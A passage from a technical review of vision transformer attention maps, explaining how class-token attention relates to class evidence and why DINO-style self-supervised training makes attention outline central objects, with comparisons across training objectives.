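
For CLIP, the model trained on captions, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) reports that replacing the direct contributions of all the two-layer networks with their averages over ImageNet lowered accuracy by only 1% to 3%. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. These results don't cover indirect effects, and each two-layer network also changes what later layers receive. Still, the nonlinear part looks like a smaller problem for the formula than the other attention layers, three of which matter but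 don't appear in the usual map.

In an appendix, Brocki and colleagues instead keep the residual connection, the normalisation and the two-layer network. For a single attention head, they derive a contribution of a_j times the rate at which the score changes as the attention output moves in the direction of v_j. This has the same form as a_j (w_c · v_j), with the score's local gradient replacing the fixed vector w_c.

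To reach this result, they drop a term for the effect of a patch on the attention weights. They justify this by observing that patches with zero attention always receive a zero score in their method, and acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation. But the derivative of a softmax makes the dropped term proportional to a_j as well, so it would vanish for unattended patches anyway. Their observation therefore doesn't show that the term is small for other patches.

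The residual connection causes the most trouble in very large models. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested what they call the patch integration assumption, that the final class token is essentially a weighted average of the last layer's patch features. They used DINOv2 models of four sizes, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the versions with registers, they recomputed the attention output with the weights on the registers set to zero, leaving only the patches. They then checked whether the similarities between photographs in this output matched those in the full output.

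The agreement was almost perfect for the two smaller models but broke down as model size increased. In the largest model, the registers alone reproduced the full output better than the patches did. One photograph's attention map looked clean even though the patches' contribution was almost at right angles to the full attention output (cosine similarity −0.009).

Removing the registers doesn't solve this. In the largest DINOv2 model without them, Lappe and Giese found that most of the final class token came through the residual connection, so the last layer made only small corrections to it. In the three smaller models, the last layer changed the token a lot.

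So Σ_j a_j (w_c · v_j) is probably a fair approximation of the class score for a small or Base model. That probably includes the small DINO backbone in the burger-and-hotdog comparison, although Lappe and Giese tested only DINOv2. For the largest models, the last layer's patches may account for little of the class score, even when weighted by class.

### Where the class information sits

The formula assigns each contribution to a patch token, but people reading a heat map take each token to be a place in the picture. Earlier layers mix the patches, so the value vector at the cat's position may contain evidence about the dog. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* states that attention is a weighted sum of local data only if the tokens contain purely local information.

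In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the classifier head's weights to every patch token in every layer. This gave each token its own ranking of the classes, and they recorded how high the correct class ranked. They tested seven transformers trained with labels, using five validation images from every class of ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines.

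In the last layer of a Base model with 16-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first for 67.0% of patch tokens. The figure was 60.7% for a Base model with 32-pixel patches and 72.6% for a Large model. Random guessing among a thousand classes would get about 0.1%. The correct class also ranked first for some patch tokens in some of the images that a model misclassified.

To find out where this information came from, Vilas and colleagues blocked some of the attention in the model with 32-pixel patches. Blocking attention between different patches reduced the share of tokens whose top-ranked class was correct from 60.7% to 0.12%, about chance level. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token left that share unchanged. In this model, the patches evidently build up class information by exchanging it with one another and don't need to copy it from the class token.

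Vilas and colleagues also used the outlines to compare tokens on the object with tokens on its surroundings. The correct class came first for 71.9% of object tokens and 56.2% of context tokens. They then removed one group from the input and tested the other. The share fell to 44.7% for object tokens, while 38.7% of context tokens still ranked the correct class first with no object tokens in the input. They conclude that the head's class vectors include typical surroundings. w_c · v_j can therefore be large on a lawn either because the grass token may have absorbed information from the dog or because grass itself may count as evidence for "dog".

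They also report where class information sits in "keys" and "values". In their usage, which comes from research on language models, both are vectors in a layer's learned weight matrices, not the k_j and v_j of the attention formula. A key is a pattern that the layer detects, and the corresponding value is the update the layer makes when it detects that pattern.

In the deeper layers of most of the models, some of these value vectors resembled the head's class vectors much more closely than in a network with random weights. The peak resemblance was higher in the two-layer networks than in the attention layers. Vilas and colleagues then measured the share of tokens whose five most active keys were paired with values that favoured the correct class. This share peaked in the last layers for attention and slightly earlier for the two-layer networks, and the attention peak was generally higher.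 Attention layers thus seem to push more tokens towards the correct class than the two-layer networks do, but less strongly.

The study leaves the content of the attention keys to future work, so it doesn't establish whether the keys, which shape the map, carry class information. Even if they do, the map won't depend on the class being explained. The model would compare the key of a dog-like patch with the same class-token query whether the user asks about "dog" or "cat".

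Two later studies apply the same projection only to the class token. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) follows a Large model through its 24 layers on 5,000 images and finds that classes tend to settle in order of rank, the winning class first and the runner-up later. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the projection to find the layer at which the correct class first becomes the prediction. This approach can show at which layer a class becomes readable, but not which part of the image it came from.

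All of Vilas and colleagues' models learned from labels, with a head trained together with all or a large part of the backbone. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) tested the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained without labels, by training a linear classifier on a single random patch token from each image. The classifier reached 65.8% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary patch tokens, compared with 86.0% with the class token. Some of the patch-token accuracy is unsurprising, because the main object often fills much of the frame and a random patch may well land on it.

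On a dataset of bird species, ordinary patch tokens reached only 18.6% accuracy, against 91.3% for the class token. So their value vectors are far from identical summaries of the whole picture, and the complete detour doesn't describe this model. But the roughly 2% of its patch tokens with unusually long vectors reached 84.9%. These tend to lie in uniform areas of background, where a single patch can't show what species a bird is. The original DINO has no such outliers, so its maps are easier to interpret in this respect.

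Whole-image information can reach the background through the class token itself. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced this in a Large DINOv2 model with 100 photographs. They selected the background patches that received more of the class token's final attention than any object patch did. In the middle layers, these patches had attended strongly to the class token, with an average weight reaching 0.40 in layer 15. Their vectors grew sharply longer a few layers later, and the class token's attention to them rose after that.

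Ma and colleagues then stopped all patches from attending to the class token. The vectors of these background patches became 76% shorter, and their share of the class token's final attention fell from 0.286 to 0.115. This result is compatible with Vilas and colleagues' finding that blocking the same route made no difference to class information in a smaller, label-trained model. In Ma and colleagues' larger model, a bright background patch in the attention map may partly reflect information that the class token passed to it a few layers earlier.

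A masking experiment shows that a token's position can be misleading. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) used a Base model trained with labels and ranked each image's patches by how similar their final tokens were to the class token. They then masked patches in the input images and reran the model. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar patches first reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

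Most of the highly similar tokens lay in the background, and Shi and colleagues infer that information about the object had spread there. They ranked patches by similarity rather than attention, so this isn't a direct test of the attention map. But the finding does mean that a_j and w_dog · v_j could both be large for a patch of wall behind the dog, and painting over that patch might leave the dog score unchanged.

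## How training without labels draws attention to the main object

Using a single query per head makes the map the same for every class, but it doesn't explain why the map outlines the dog instead of the lawn. When Caron and colleagues trained their small transformer with labels, its attention maps overlapped annotated objects by 27.3%, compared with 45.9% for DINO. So the outlines depend on how DINO trains the network, although its objective doesn't refer to classes, outlines or attention.

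### What DINO rewards

DINO trains two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. Each copy has a small network called the projection head, which takes the class token as input and outputs 65,536 numbers. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, which resemble class scores but have no predefined meaning. Researchers discard the projection head after training.

For every photograph, the program makes two large crops and several small ones. In the basic setting, a large crop covers more than half of the photograph and a small one less than half, although Caron and colleagues got the best accuracy when the dividing line was about 30% of the photograph. The program resizes the large crops to 224 pixels and the small ones to 96, then changes their colours and blurs some of them.

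The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the large ones. Training minimises the cross-entropy between their output distributions, P_t for the teacher and P_s for the student:

L = Σ_x Σ_{x′≠x} H(P_t(x), P_s(x′)), where H(a, b) = −Σ_i a_i log b_i

Here x stands for each of the two large crops and x′ for every other crop. With ten small crops, this makes 22 comparisons, and in 20 of them the student sees only a small crop. Suppose a large crop shows a dog on a lawn in front of a fence, and a small crop shows only the dog's ear and some grass. The student lowers the loss by using the ear and the grass to match the teacher's output for the whole scene.

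Gradients flow only into the student. The teacher's parameters follow the student's as a moving average:

θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s

The factor λ starts at 0.996, so each step initially moves the teacher 0.4% of the way towards the student, and λ rises to 1 by the end of training. Slow updates improve accuracy. When Caron and colleagues copied the student into the teacher at every step, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, which is chance level. Using the student from the previous pass through the data as the teacher gave 66.6%, and using the moving average gave 72.8%. The averaged teacher was also more accurate than the student throughout training, so the student always had a better network to imitate.

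Two operations on the teacher's output prevent collapse, in which both networks produce the same output for every photograph. Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's recent outputs, which brings a number that is high for every photograph down to the level of the others. Sharpening divides the outputs by a small temperature before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. For example, two outputs of 0.5 and 0.4 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at the student's temperature of 0.1, but 0.92 and 0.08 at the teacher's initial temperature of 0.04.

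When Caron and colleagues removed centring, the teacher put all its probability on one output, and when they removed sharpening, it spread the probability evenly over all outputs. Either way, the output no longer depended on the photograph. With both operations, the class token has to carry information that stays the same across crops of one photograph but differs between photographs.

### How agreement could steer attention

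The loss reaches the queries and keys only through the class token. In the simplified last layer from the previous section, z = Σ_j a_j v_j, with the weights a_j coming from a softmax over scores s_j. Let g be the direction in which a small move of z lowers the loss fastest. Differentiating the softmax gives the rate at which raising the score of patch j lowers the loss:

a_j (g · v_j − g · z)

Since z is the weighted average of the value vectors, under any loss a patch gains attention if its value vector points along g more than z does, and loses attention otherwise. In training with labels, moving z along g raises the score of the correct class, while in DINO it brings the student's output closer to the teacher's output for a different crop.

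Patches gain attention when they help predict another crop of the same image. A dog that appears in both crops is much more useful for this than a fence post that appears in only one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) explained DINO's maps this way in *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning*, writing that "main objects remain as the major invariance factor in different augmented views". They qualified the explanation with "probably", and they looked at example maps without varying what the crops shared.

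Attending to any patch that helps predict the other crop can lower the loss, even if the patch shows nothing that appears in that crop. If dogs in the training photographs usually stand on grass, a crop of bare grass is some evidence for a dog in the rest of the picture, so attending to the grass lowers the loss. Content that appears in both crops is probably still the most reliable predictor.

Crops include the middle of a photograph more often than its corners. A crop that covers half of the photograph's area and has the same proportions is 71% as wide and 71% as tall, so it always includes roughly the central sixth of the picture. A crop that covers 10% of the area and is equally likely to land anywhere includes the exact centre 21% of the time, but a point 5% in from two edges only about 0.5% of the time. Whatever is in the middle therefore appears in far more pairs of crops than whatever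 is in a corner.

Things that photographers put in the middle of a photograph recur across crops, and the network can learn to recognise things of that kind. It has to rely on what the crops show, because it receives each one as a complete picture with no record of where it came from, and so can't simply attend to the middle of the original photograph.

*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes ImageNet pictures as mostly showing a single object near the centre, so random crops nearly always include part of that object and rarely include a competing one. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) finds a centre bias in every image dataset it examines, including two that other researchers had built to be difficult. Zooming in on the centre of those pictures raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained models.

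In this explanation, the loss is exact, the gradient rule is exact for a simplified layer, the crop probabilities follow from geometry, and the centre bias of the datasets is well documented. But it is a conjecture that these together produce the outlines people see in trained networks, because all twelve layers change at once and training can change the value vectors as easily as the attention weights. The network could also lower the loss by copying information about the dog into every patch without changing its attention.

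### Evidence for and against the explanation

If agreement between crops produces the outlines, other methods that reward it should produce them too. Caron and colleagues trained the same small transformer with three of them, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, which differ from DINO in how they compare outputs and avoid collapse. The overlap between their attention maps and the objects was between 46.3% and 47.8%, slightly higher than DINO's. The details of DINO's teacher, centring and sharpening therefore can't explain why its maps outline objects, although DINO needs them to train.

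The small crops also have little effect on how well the class token's attention fits objects. With only the two large crops, the overlap between DINO's attention and the objects was 45.1% instead of 45.9%. In a separate comparison, removing the small crops lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9%, so matching small parts to the whole makes the class token much better at telling classes apart. The small change in overlap suggests that comparing two large views is enough for the attention to outline a dog, without also comparing the dog's ear with the whole dog.

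*DinoTwins* (2025) includes a model trained with Barlow Twins, which also rewards agreement between crops but prevents collapse by reducing redundancy among the output numbers. That model's attention still fell on the salient regions, but it was more diffuse than DINO's and fitted the edges of objects less well. Although this is a judgement from example pictures, it suggests that the way a method compares outputs can affect how sharp the maps are.

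Li and colleagues report a result that is harder to explain by the objective alone. They applied DINO's loss to a Swin transformer, which merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper, so that a 224-pixel image ends up as 49 tokens instead of 196. The object outlines disappeared from the last layer's attention, yet a linear head on this model reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as on the small DINO transformer. A network can evidently satisfy the objective and classify well without attending to objects.

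Merging patches may not be the only reason the outlines disappeared, because Li and colleagues also averaged the Swin model's final tokens to get the output for a crop, where DINO uses a class token. When they compared two versions of the same photograph, the Swin model's closest matches between regions tended to be pairs of background patches, and these matches were often wrong. They point out that two averages can agree even if the individual regions don't. Across the ImageNet validation images, the Swin model matched 66% of regions correctly, compared with 95% for the plain transformer.

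Li and colleagues fixed this by adding a second loss that compares regions directly. For each region in the student's crop, the program finds the most similar region in the teacher's crop, and the student learns to match the teacher's output for it. Matching accuracy rose to 91%. Different heads began to attend to different regions, rather than simply outlining the main object again. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because each head takes on some of the many matching tasks.

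Agreement between crops may explain DINO's attention maps, but it is not the only way to get maps that outline objects. Walmer and colleagues found that in some masked-reconstruction models, the attention maps of the best heads overlap with objects about as well as DINO's do.

### A model in which the largest area wins

The training of a twelve-layer network is hard to analyze mathematically. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) instead studied a network and a set of images simple enough for them to prove where the attention ends up.

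Huang and colleagues assign each image to a cluster, and each cluster divides the P patches into areas in its own way. All patches in an area have the same content, apart from some added noise in the contrastive case, and the contents of different areas are orthogonal vectors. One area, called global, is large, and the others, called local, are small. Huang and colleagues compare the global area to an animal's overall look, such as its fur colour, and the local areas to details such as the texture of leaves in the background.

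The size of the global area grows as P^κ_c, with κ_c above 0.5, and the size of a local area as P^κ_s, with κ_s at most 0.5. They measure the imbalance by an "information gap":

Δ = (1 − κ_s) − 2(1 − κ_c)

With 196 patches and constant factors ignored, exponents of 0.9 and 0.4 give a global area of about 116 patches and local areas of about 8, with Δ = 0.4. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.5 give about 24 and 14 patches, with Δ = −0.3. The theorems apply to large P and exclude values of Δ close to zero, but they cover both kinds of imbalance.

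The network is a single attention layer with one head. Every patch starts by attending equally to all patches, and gradient descent then adjusts one matrix that combines the queries and keys. Contrastive training makes two views of an image by hiding random patches, then rewards similarity between the two views and penalises similarity to other images.

Huang and colleagues prove that this training brings the loss very close to its minimum and that, with high probability, every patch puts nearly all its attention on the global area, wherever the patch is. A patch of leaves in the corner attends to the animal just as the animal's own patches do. This happens even when the global area is only slightly larger than the others.

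Masked reconstruction gives the opposite result. To fill in a hidden patch of leaves, the network needs to copy from visible patches of leaves, and patches of the animal don't help. A proof shows that each hidden patch ends up attending almost entirely to the visible patches of its own area, whether that area is large or small. When Δ is positive, the attention of a patch in a local area shifts in two phases. It first moves away from the global area, which initially receives far more attention because of its size, and only then concentrates on the patch's own area.

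A small calculation shows why size matters so much in the contrastive case. Suppose that an image has three areas with 60%, 20% and 20% of the patches. With uniform attention, the areas receive shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in both views. Because the contents are orthogonal, the similarity of the two views is the sum of the products of the shares:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

Now hold the second view fixed and ask how the similarity changes as the attention score of an area rises in the first view. If a_i and b_i are the area's shares in the two views, the gradient is a_i (b_i − 0.44), which is the rule from the simplified layer again:

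| Area | Share of attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6 | 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.44) = +0.096 |
| Small | 0.2 | 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.44) = −0.048 |
| Small | 0.2 | 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.44) = −0.048 |

The large area gains attention and both small areas lose it. If the scores in both views change by exactly these amounts, the large area's share rises to 0.634 and the similarity rises to 0.469, so the large area's advantage grows with each step. Putting all the attention on one of the small areas would also give a perfect similarity of 1, but training that starts from uniform attention moves away from that solution.

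The calculation favours the larger area regardless of what it depicts. If the lawn fills 60% of the picture and the dog 20%, it favours the lawn. But the calculation covers only the alignment term, the part of the loss that rewards similarity between views of one image. The full contrastive loss also penalises similarity to other images, so it should penalise attention to a lawn that looks like every other lawn. DINO has no such penalty, but centring may have a similar effect because it subtracts output common to many photographs.

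Huang and colleagues' theorem includes the penalty, but it doesn't predict whether a large, common background or a small, distinctive subject would attract the attention in a real photograph. In their data, the contents of all areas in all clusters are orthogonal, so no lawn ever appears in both the dog cluster and the horse cluster. The largest area is also always distinctive, so the data can't show whether size or distinctiveness would prevail.

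Several other simplifications limit what the theorem can explain about DINO. The value vectors are fixed copies of the patch contents, so training can change only where the network attends, while a real network can also change what each patch contributes. A real network also has many layers, so its patches exchange information before the last attention step, which a single-layer model leaves out. The model uses a contrastive loss instead of DINO's. It also has no class token, and its output is an average over all patches. The theorem therefore describes where patches attend, and applying it to the class token's attention map is an analogy.

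Random hiding is also a poor approximation of cropping, because it removes patches at the same rate everywhere, whereas random crops include the middle of the picture more often than the corners. The theorem explains attention to the main object by its size, while the argument about crops explains it by how often the object appears across crops. The subject of a typical ImageNet photograph is both large and central, so the two explanations predict the same attention map.

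Li and colleagues' observations of DINO resemble the theorem's prediction. The last layer's attention covered the foreground object whether the query came from a patch on the object or one in the background. Huang and colleagues also report that patches in real MAE models attend to more varied places than those in DINO or MoCo models.

### Photographs without a central subject

Crowded scenes can test this explanation, because two crops of a street photo may have little in common. If the explanation is right, a network trained on such pictures will attend less consistently to single objects.

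*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* offers some indirect evidence. It compares contrastive training on whole photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many objects, with training on boxes cropped around the individual objects. The network trained on the boxes was better at telling objects apart. The paper concludes that aggressive cropping is harmful unless each picture is centred on an object.

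*Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) disputes this. In its experiments, training on COCO or OpenImages, which also contains complex scenes, was not significantly worse overall than training on a subset of ImageNet. ImageNet did better with a linear head when the test pictures also showed single objects, such as cars or pets, and the earlier comparison had used only tests of that kind. The paper adds that the training signal stays meaningful even when the crops overlap less, which agrees with the point that crops need only predict each other.

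Both papers measure how useful the features are for later tasks, not where a class token attends. The Swin model showed that good features and object-shaped attention don't always occur together, so this dispute can't settle the question about attention maps.

*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) describes a method that finds objects using contrastively trained networks. On a dataset of bird photographs, the method picks out the branches along with the birds. This would be expected if the network responds to whatever recurs across crops, since crops that contain a bird usually contain its branch too. *Weakly-supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2023) describes DINO's features as noisy on natural scenes and attributes this to DINO's training on ImageNet's object-centred pictures. That is plausible, but crowded scenes may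 be harder for any network, whatever it was trained on.

Among studies that train on scenes, *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?* (Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues, 2023) uses the method closest to DINO's. Its dataset consists of ten high-resolution videos, averaging more than an hour and a half. Nine were filmed by people walking through cities such as Bangkok and Venice, and one was filmed on a wildlife safari. Most frames show many objects, with none deliberately placed in the middle by a photographer.

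DoRA extends DINO to follow objects from frame to frame. It takes the class token's attention from a few randomly chosen heads in one frame, uses each head's map to build a vector summarizing what that head attends to, and searches for matching patches in a later frame. The researchers hoped each head would pick out its own object, but the resulting maps overlapped and none marked out a single object. So they added a step that assigns patches to the summary vectors as evenly as possible. In their example, three maps then separated three objects.

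With this step, training on a single video gave better results in scene segmentation and object detection than training DINO on ImageNet. So a network can learn useful features without pictures that have a central subject. But the overlapping maps are weaker evidence about the cause of DINO's outlines, because they show attention from summary vectors to a later frame rather than the class token's map. Venkataramanan and colleagues also don't compare them with the same maps from a network trained on ImageNet.

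A cleaner test would train the same architecture with DINO's loss on two equally large sets of photographs, one with central subjects and one without, and compare the class token's attention maps on a common set of images. None of these studies did that. The argument that centred photographs play a role therefore rests mainly on the geometry of cropping and on where photographers tend to put their subjects.

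### Changing the objective

Researchers have tested the role of the objective more directly by altering it. An early attempt, *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022), adds a loss that encourages each head's attention to form compact clusters. DINO's heads usually attended only to the main foreground object, but with the extra loss some covered other things, such as a sink beside a cat, or the road and sky around a train. The differences were subtle for DINO and much clearer for MoCo-v3, whose attention had been spread over the whole image.

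Nozawa and colleagues went further by linking heads to regions of the image. They averaged each head's attention map in a Large DINOv2 model with registers over the ImageNet validation set and found that most heads concentrated on the centre. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, all 16 heads attended at least partly to the box. They suspected this was because part of the box was in the middle of the picture.

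They then trained new models from scratch with two added losses. For each training image, they drew a random box, much like one of DINO's small crops. For the inside-focus loss, they kept the five heads with the most attention inside the box, turned off the other eleven and scaled up the five to compensate. The student processed the whole image with these five heads, and the loss trained it to match the teacher's output for the box alone. For the outside-focus loss, they kept the five heads that attended most to the area outside the box and trained the student to match the teacher's output for the image with the box masked out.

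Neither loss needs labels or annotations. In the combined version, each gets a weight of 0.05, and the weight of the original DINO loss drops from 1 to 0.9. The table compares that version with ordinary DINOv2 training on the same images for the same number of steps.

| Measure | DINOv2 | With both added losses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with objects on ImageNet pictures (mean intersection over union) | 63.67% | 67.29% |
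| Spread of attention in a single head (1 = uniform) | 0.884 | 0.749 |
| Spread of the average over heads (1 = uniform) | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Linear-head accuracy on ImageNet | 82.6% | 81.8% |

Each head's attention became more concentrated, but the average over heads stayed almost as broad as before, so the heads must have been concentrating on different places. In the doughnut picture, several heads attended mainly to one doughnut each, and another attended to the box but not the doughnuts.

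Classification became slightly worse. Nozawa and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet classification assigns each picture one label, usually for a dominant object near the centre, and DINO's original loss suits such pictures well. This fits the idea that attending to the central subject helps with that kind of data. The drop was smaller with a linear head than with nearest neighbours, so much of the class information was probably still there but less prominent in the class token.

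The experiment is good evidence that the objective helps determine where heads attend. The architecture, images and number of steps were the same, and a modest change to the loss moved the heads' attention away from the centre. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the added losses require extra passes through the network and training took almost twice as long. But longer training with the old loss seems unlikely to spread the heads' attention across the picture like this.

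Nozawa and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for the explanation based on crops. The added losses also reward agreement between two versions of an image, but they choose heads by their attention, which connects attention to the objective much more directly than DINO does. The study showed that heads come to specialise in regions when part of the loss requires certain heads to match a particular region. This is consistent with the crop explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the study didn't test whether the outlines disappear without the reward for crop agreement.

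The effect on outlines also varied between models. Used alone, the inside-focus loss gave an overlap of 63.93% and the outside-focus loss 63.65%, almost the same as the original, even though the heads had visibly changed. The inside-focus loss improved segmentation near the edges of pictures but worsened it in the middle, and these effects roughly cancelled out. In a Large model without registers, either loss alone raised the overlap by about nine points or more, from a much lower 51.94%.

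None of this makes the maps class-sensitive, because each head still produces one map for all classes. Nozawa and colleagues' method can also select heads after training, but only if the user first draws a box around the dog.

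## What attention highlights after different kinds of training

If the training objective influences attention, networks with the same architecture should produce different attention maps when trained with different objectives. Most comparisons of these maps measure how well they match the objects in an image.

### From a smooth map to a score

To compare DINO with training on labels, Caron and colleagues turned each attention map into a mask by keeping the patches with the highest attention until these held 60% of the total. They then compared the mask with the annotated objects in PASCAL VOC using the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union.

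Suppose a picture has five patches with attention weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. The first two hold 65% of the attention, so they form the mask. If the dog fills the first and third patches, the mask and the dog overlap in one patch out of the three they cover in total, so the score is 33%.

The table gives their results for small transformers, in percent.

| Patch size | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
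|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

If attention is spread evenly, 60% of the attention covers 60% of the patches. In a picture where objects fill 26% of the area, choosing 60% of the patches at random would score about 22%. The network with random weights therefore scores about the same as a map with no information about objects, and the label-trained network with 8-pixel patches scores barely higher. DINO scores slightly lower with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones, although the finer grid makes its maps look much crisper.

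Caron and colleagues used the best head of each network, not the average over heads. A user without annotated masks can't tell which head is best, and the average may fit objects less well. Differences in the choice of head and threshold also make scores from different papers hard to compare. The 58.1% that Nozawa and colleagues measured for a DINOv2 model comes from averaged heads and a different threshold, so it doesn't show that DINOv2's maps fit objects better than DINO's.

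The label-trained network does represent where objects are. Caron and colleagues also tracked an object's outline from the first frame of a video through later frames by matching patch tokens. With 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 69.9 on a combined measure of region and contour accuracy, and the label-trained network scored 66.0. This gap is much smaller than in the attention test, where DINO's score was almost twice as high. After training with labels, the patch tokens still seem to contain most of the layout, but the class token's last-layer attention doesn't follow it.

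### Six networks of the same design

In a broader study, Walmer and colleagues compared six Base models with 16-pixel patches, two from each of their three groups of training methods. They ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 50 classes, through every model and averaged the class token's attention maps separately for each head and layer. They also measured how well a nearest-neighbour vote on the class tokens predicted ImageNet classes.

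| Model | Training | Average attention in the later layers | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | labels | sparse repeating patterns | 83.8% |
| CLIP | captions | sparse repeating patterns | 75.8% |
| DINO | agreement between crops | centred blobs | 76.1% |
| MoCo-v3 | agreement between crops | centred blobs | 71.6% |
| MAE | reconstruction | varied | 45.2% |
| BEiT | reconstruction | varied | 26.8% |

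The accuracies are for each model's best layer, which is the last one for every model except BEiT, where it is layer 8.

A centred blob could be the average of many maps that each follow an object, since most objects are near the middle of the photograph. It could also come from heads that attend to the middle regardless of what is there. Walmer and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the good fit between single maps and objects supports it. But the second may also contribute, at least in DINOv2, where every head attended partly to a box behind the doughnuts in the doughnut picture.

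The heads of MAE and BEiT attend to more varied places. Walmer and colleagues suggest this is because the models have to reconstruct every part of the picture, including the background.

In the label-trained model and CLIP, attention from the middle layers onwards falls on a few scattered spots with no apparent relation to the scene. The same pattern recurs across heads and layers, in the attention of both the patches and the class token. Walmer and colleagues suspect that the model has already processed the structure of the scene by these layers and uses them to prepare the final decision. In the label-trained model, the class information in the tokens keeps improving across these layers while the maps deteriorate.

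Walmer and colleagues then measured how well attention matched objects at each layer. They made masks with the same 60% rule and compared those from the best head in each layer with outlines from PartImageNet, a dataset of annotated object parts. In all six models, the overlap levelled off at around layers 3 to 6. It later dropped in the label-trained model and CLIP, at the depth where the scattered spots appear. The other four models had heads with good overlap, and those of MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT were comparable to DINO's.

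So a network trained with labels also separates foreground from background, and its attention shows this for a few layers. Caron and colleagues measured the gap of almost 19 points between DINO and label training at the last layer. The two kinds of training would have looked much more alike if they had compared middle layers.

Whether an attention map is neat or speckled is poor evidence of whether the network can tell classes apart. The label-trained model has the highest accuracy but some of the worst late maps. MAE has heads that outline objects about as well as DINO's, but its accuracy is 31 points lower.

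The label-trained model outlines objects less well than the self-supervised one, and its attention maps are no more class-sensitive. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, its map has the same scattered spots for "dog" as for "cat".

### When every patch has the same map

Every patch token also has a query, so one can draw an attention map for any patch. Instead of relying on the class token's single map, a user might select a patch on the dog and hope that its attention covers only the dog.

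In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the attention maps of individual patches in two Base models, MoCo-v3 and the masked-reconstruction model SimMIM. In the later layers of MoCo-v3, two patches from different parts of an image had almost identical maps, both showing the shape of the main object. In SimMIM, each patch attended mainly to its surroundings and to similar patches. In *Learning with Unmasked Tokens Drives Stronger Vision Learners*, Kim, Chun and colleagues (2023) saw the same local attention in the last layer of MAE, whether the selected patch was on an animal or in the background.

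Park and colleagues call the behaviour of MoCo-v3 "attention collapse into homogeneity" and measure it with normalised mutual information. Imagine choosing one of the N patches at random as the query q, and then choosing a second patch k with a probability equal to the attention that q gives it. If the choice of q reveals a lot about k, attention depends strongly on the query. The measure is

NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

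The entropy H is the uncertainty about a patch before anything else is known, and the mutual information I(q, k) is how much knowing q reduces the uncertainty about k. Dividing by the entropies puts the result between 0 and 1.

A picture with four patches, two of a dog and two of a lawn, illustrates the measure. Its four queries are equally likely, so H(q) is always 2 bits.

| Where each patch attends | H(k) | I(q, k) | NMI |
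|---|---|---|---|
| Only to itself | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Equally to both patches of its own kind | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Equally to both dog patches, whatever the query | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Equally to all four patches, whatever the query | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

A value near zero means that all patches have nearly the same attention map, but it doesn't show what that map looks like. The value would be zero if every patch attended only to the dog, and also if every patch attended evenly to the whole picture. Park and colleagues therefore need their example pictures to show that the shared map has the shape of an object.

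In the later layers, MoCo-v3 had far lower normalised mutual information than SimMIM. DINO and a variant of MoCo-v3 without the slowly updated network also had low values, while BEiT and MAE had higher ones. Smaller versions of MoCo-v3 and SimMIM showed the same pattern. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' theorem about which areas patches attend to, and with Li and colleagues' observation that DINO's background patches attend to the foreground object.

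When attention collapses so that all patches attend to the same places, the layer adds nearly the same vector to every patch token. Park and colleagues found that the tokens of one picture then move closer together, while the centres of different pictures' token clusters move apart. This helps a linear head separate pictures but makes the patches within a picture harder to tell apart.

Park and colleagues also report collapse across heads. The outputs of different heads were more alike in the contrastive model, and going from the Small to the Base model, which doubles the number of heads from 6 to 12, hardly made them more varied. This seems to conflict with the DINO pictures, in which different heads highlight a flag or some bushes. The choice of photographs may explain some of the difference. Park and colleagues used ImageNet pictures, and if a picture has only one prominent object, heads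 that all attend to objects will highlight the same place.

Attention can collapse even when the contrastive loss is only a small part of the objective. Park and colleagues trained a model on a weighted sum of contrastive and reconstruction losses, with a weight of only 0.2 on the contrastive loss. Its attention depended on the query in the early layers but not in the last ones. Models trained on the combined loss could outperform those trained on either loss alone, both with a linear head and after fine-tuning. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also combine an image-level loss with a reconstruction loss, so their late layers may behave similarly, but Park and colleagues didn't test them.

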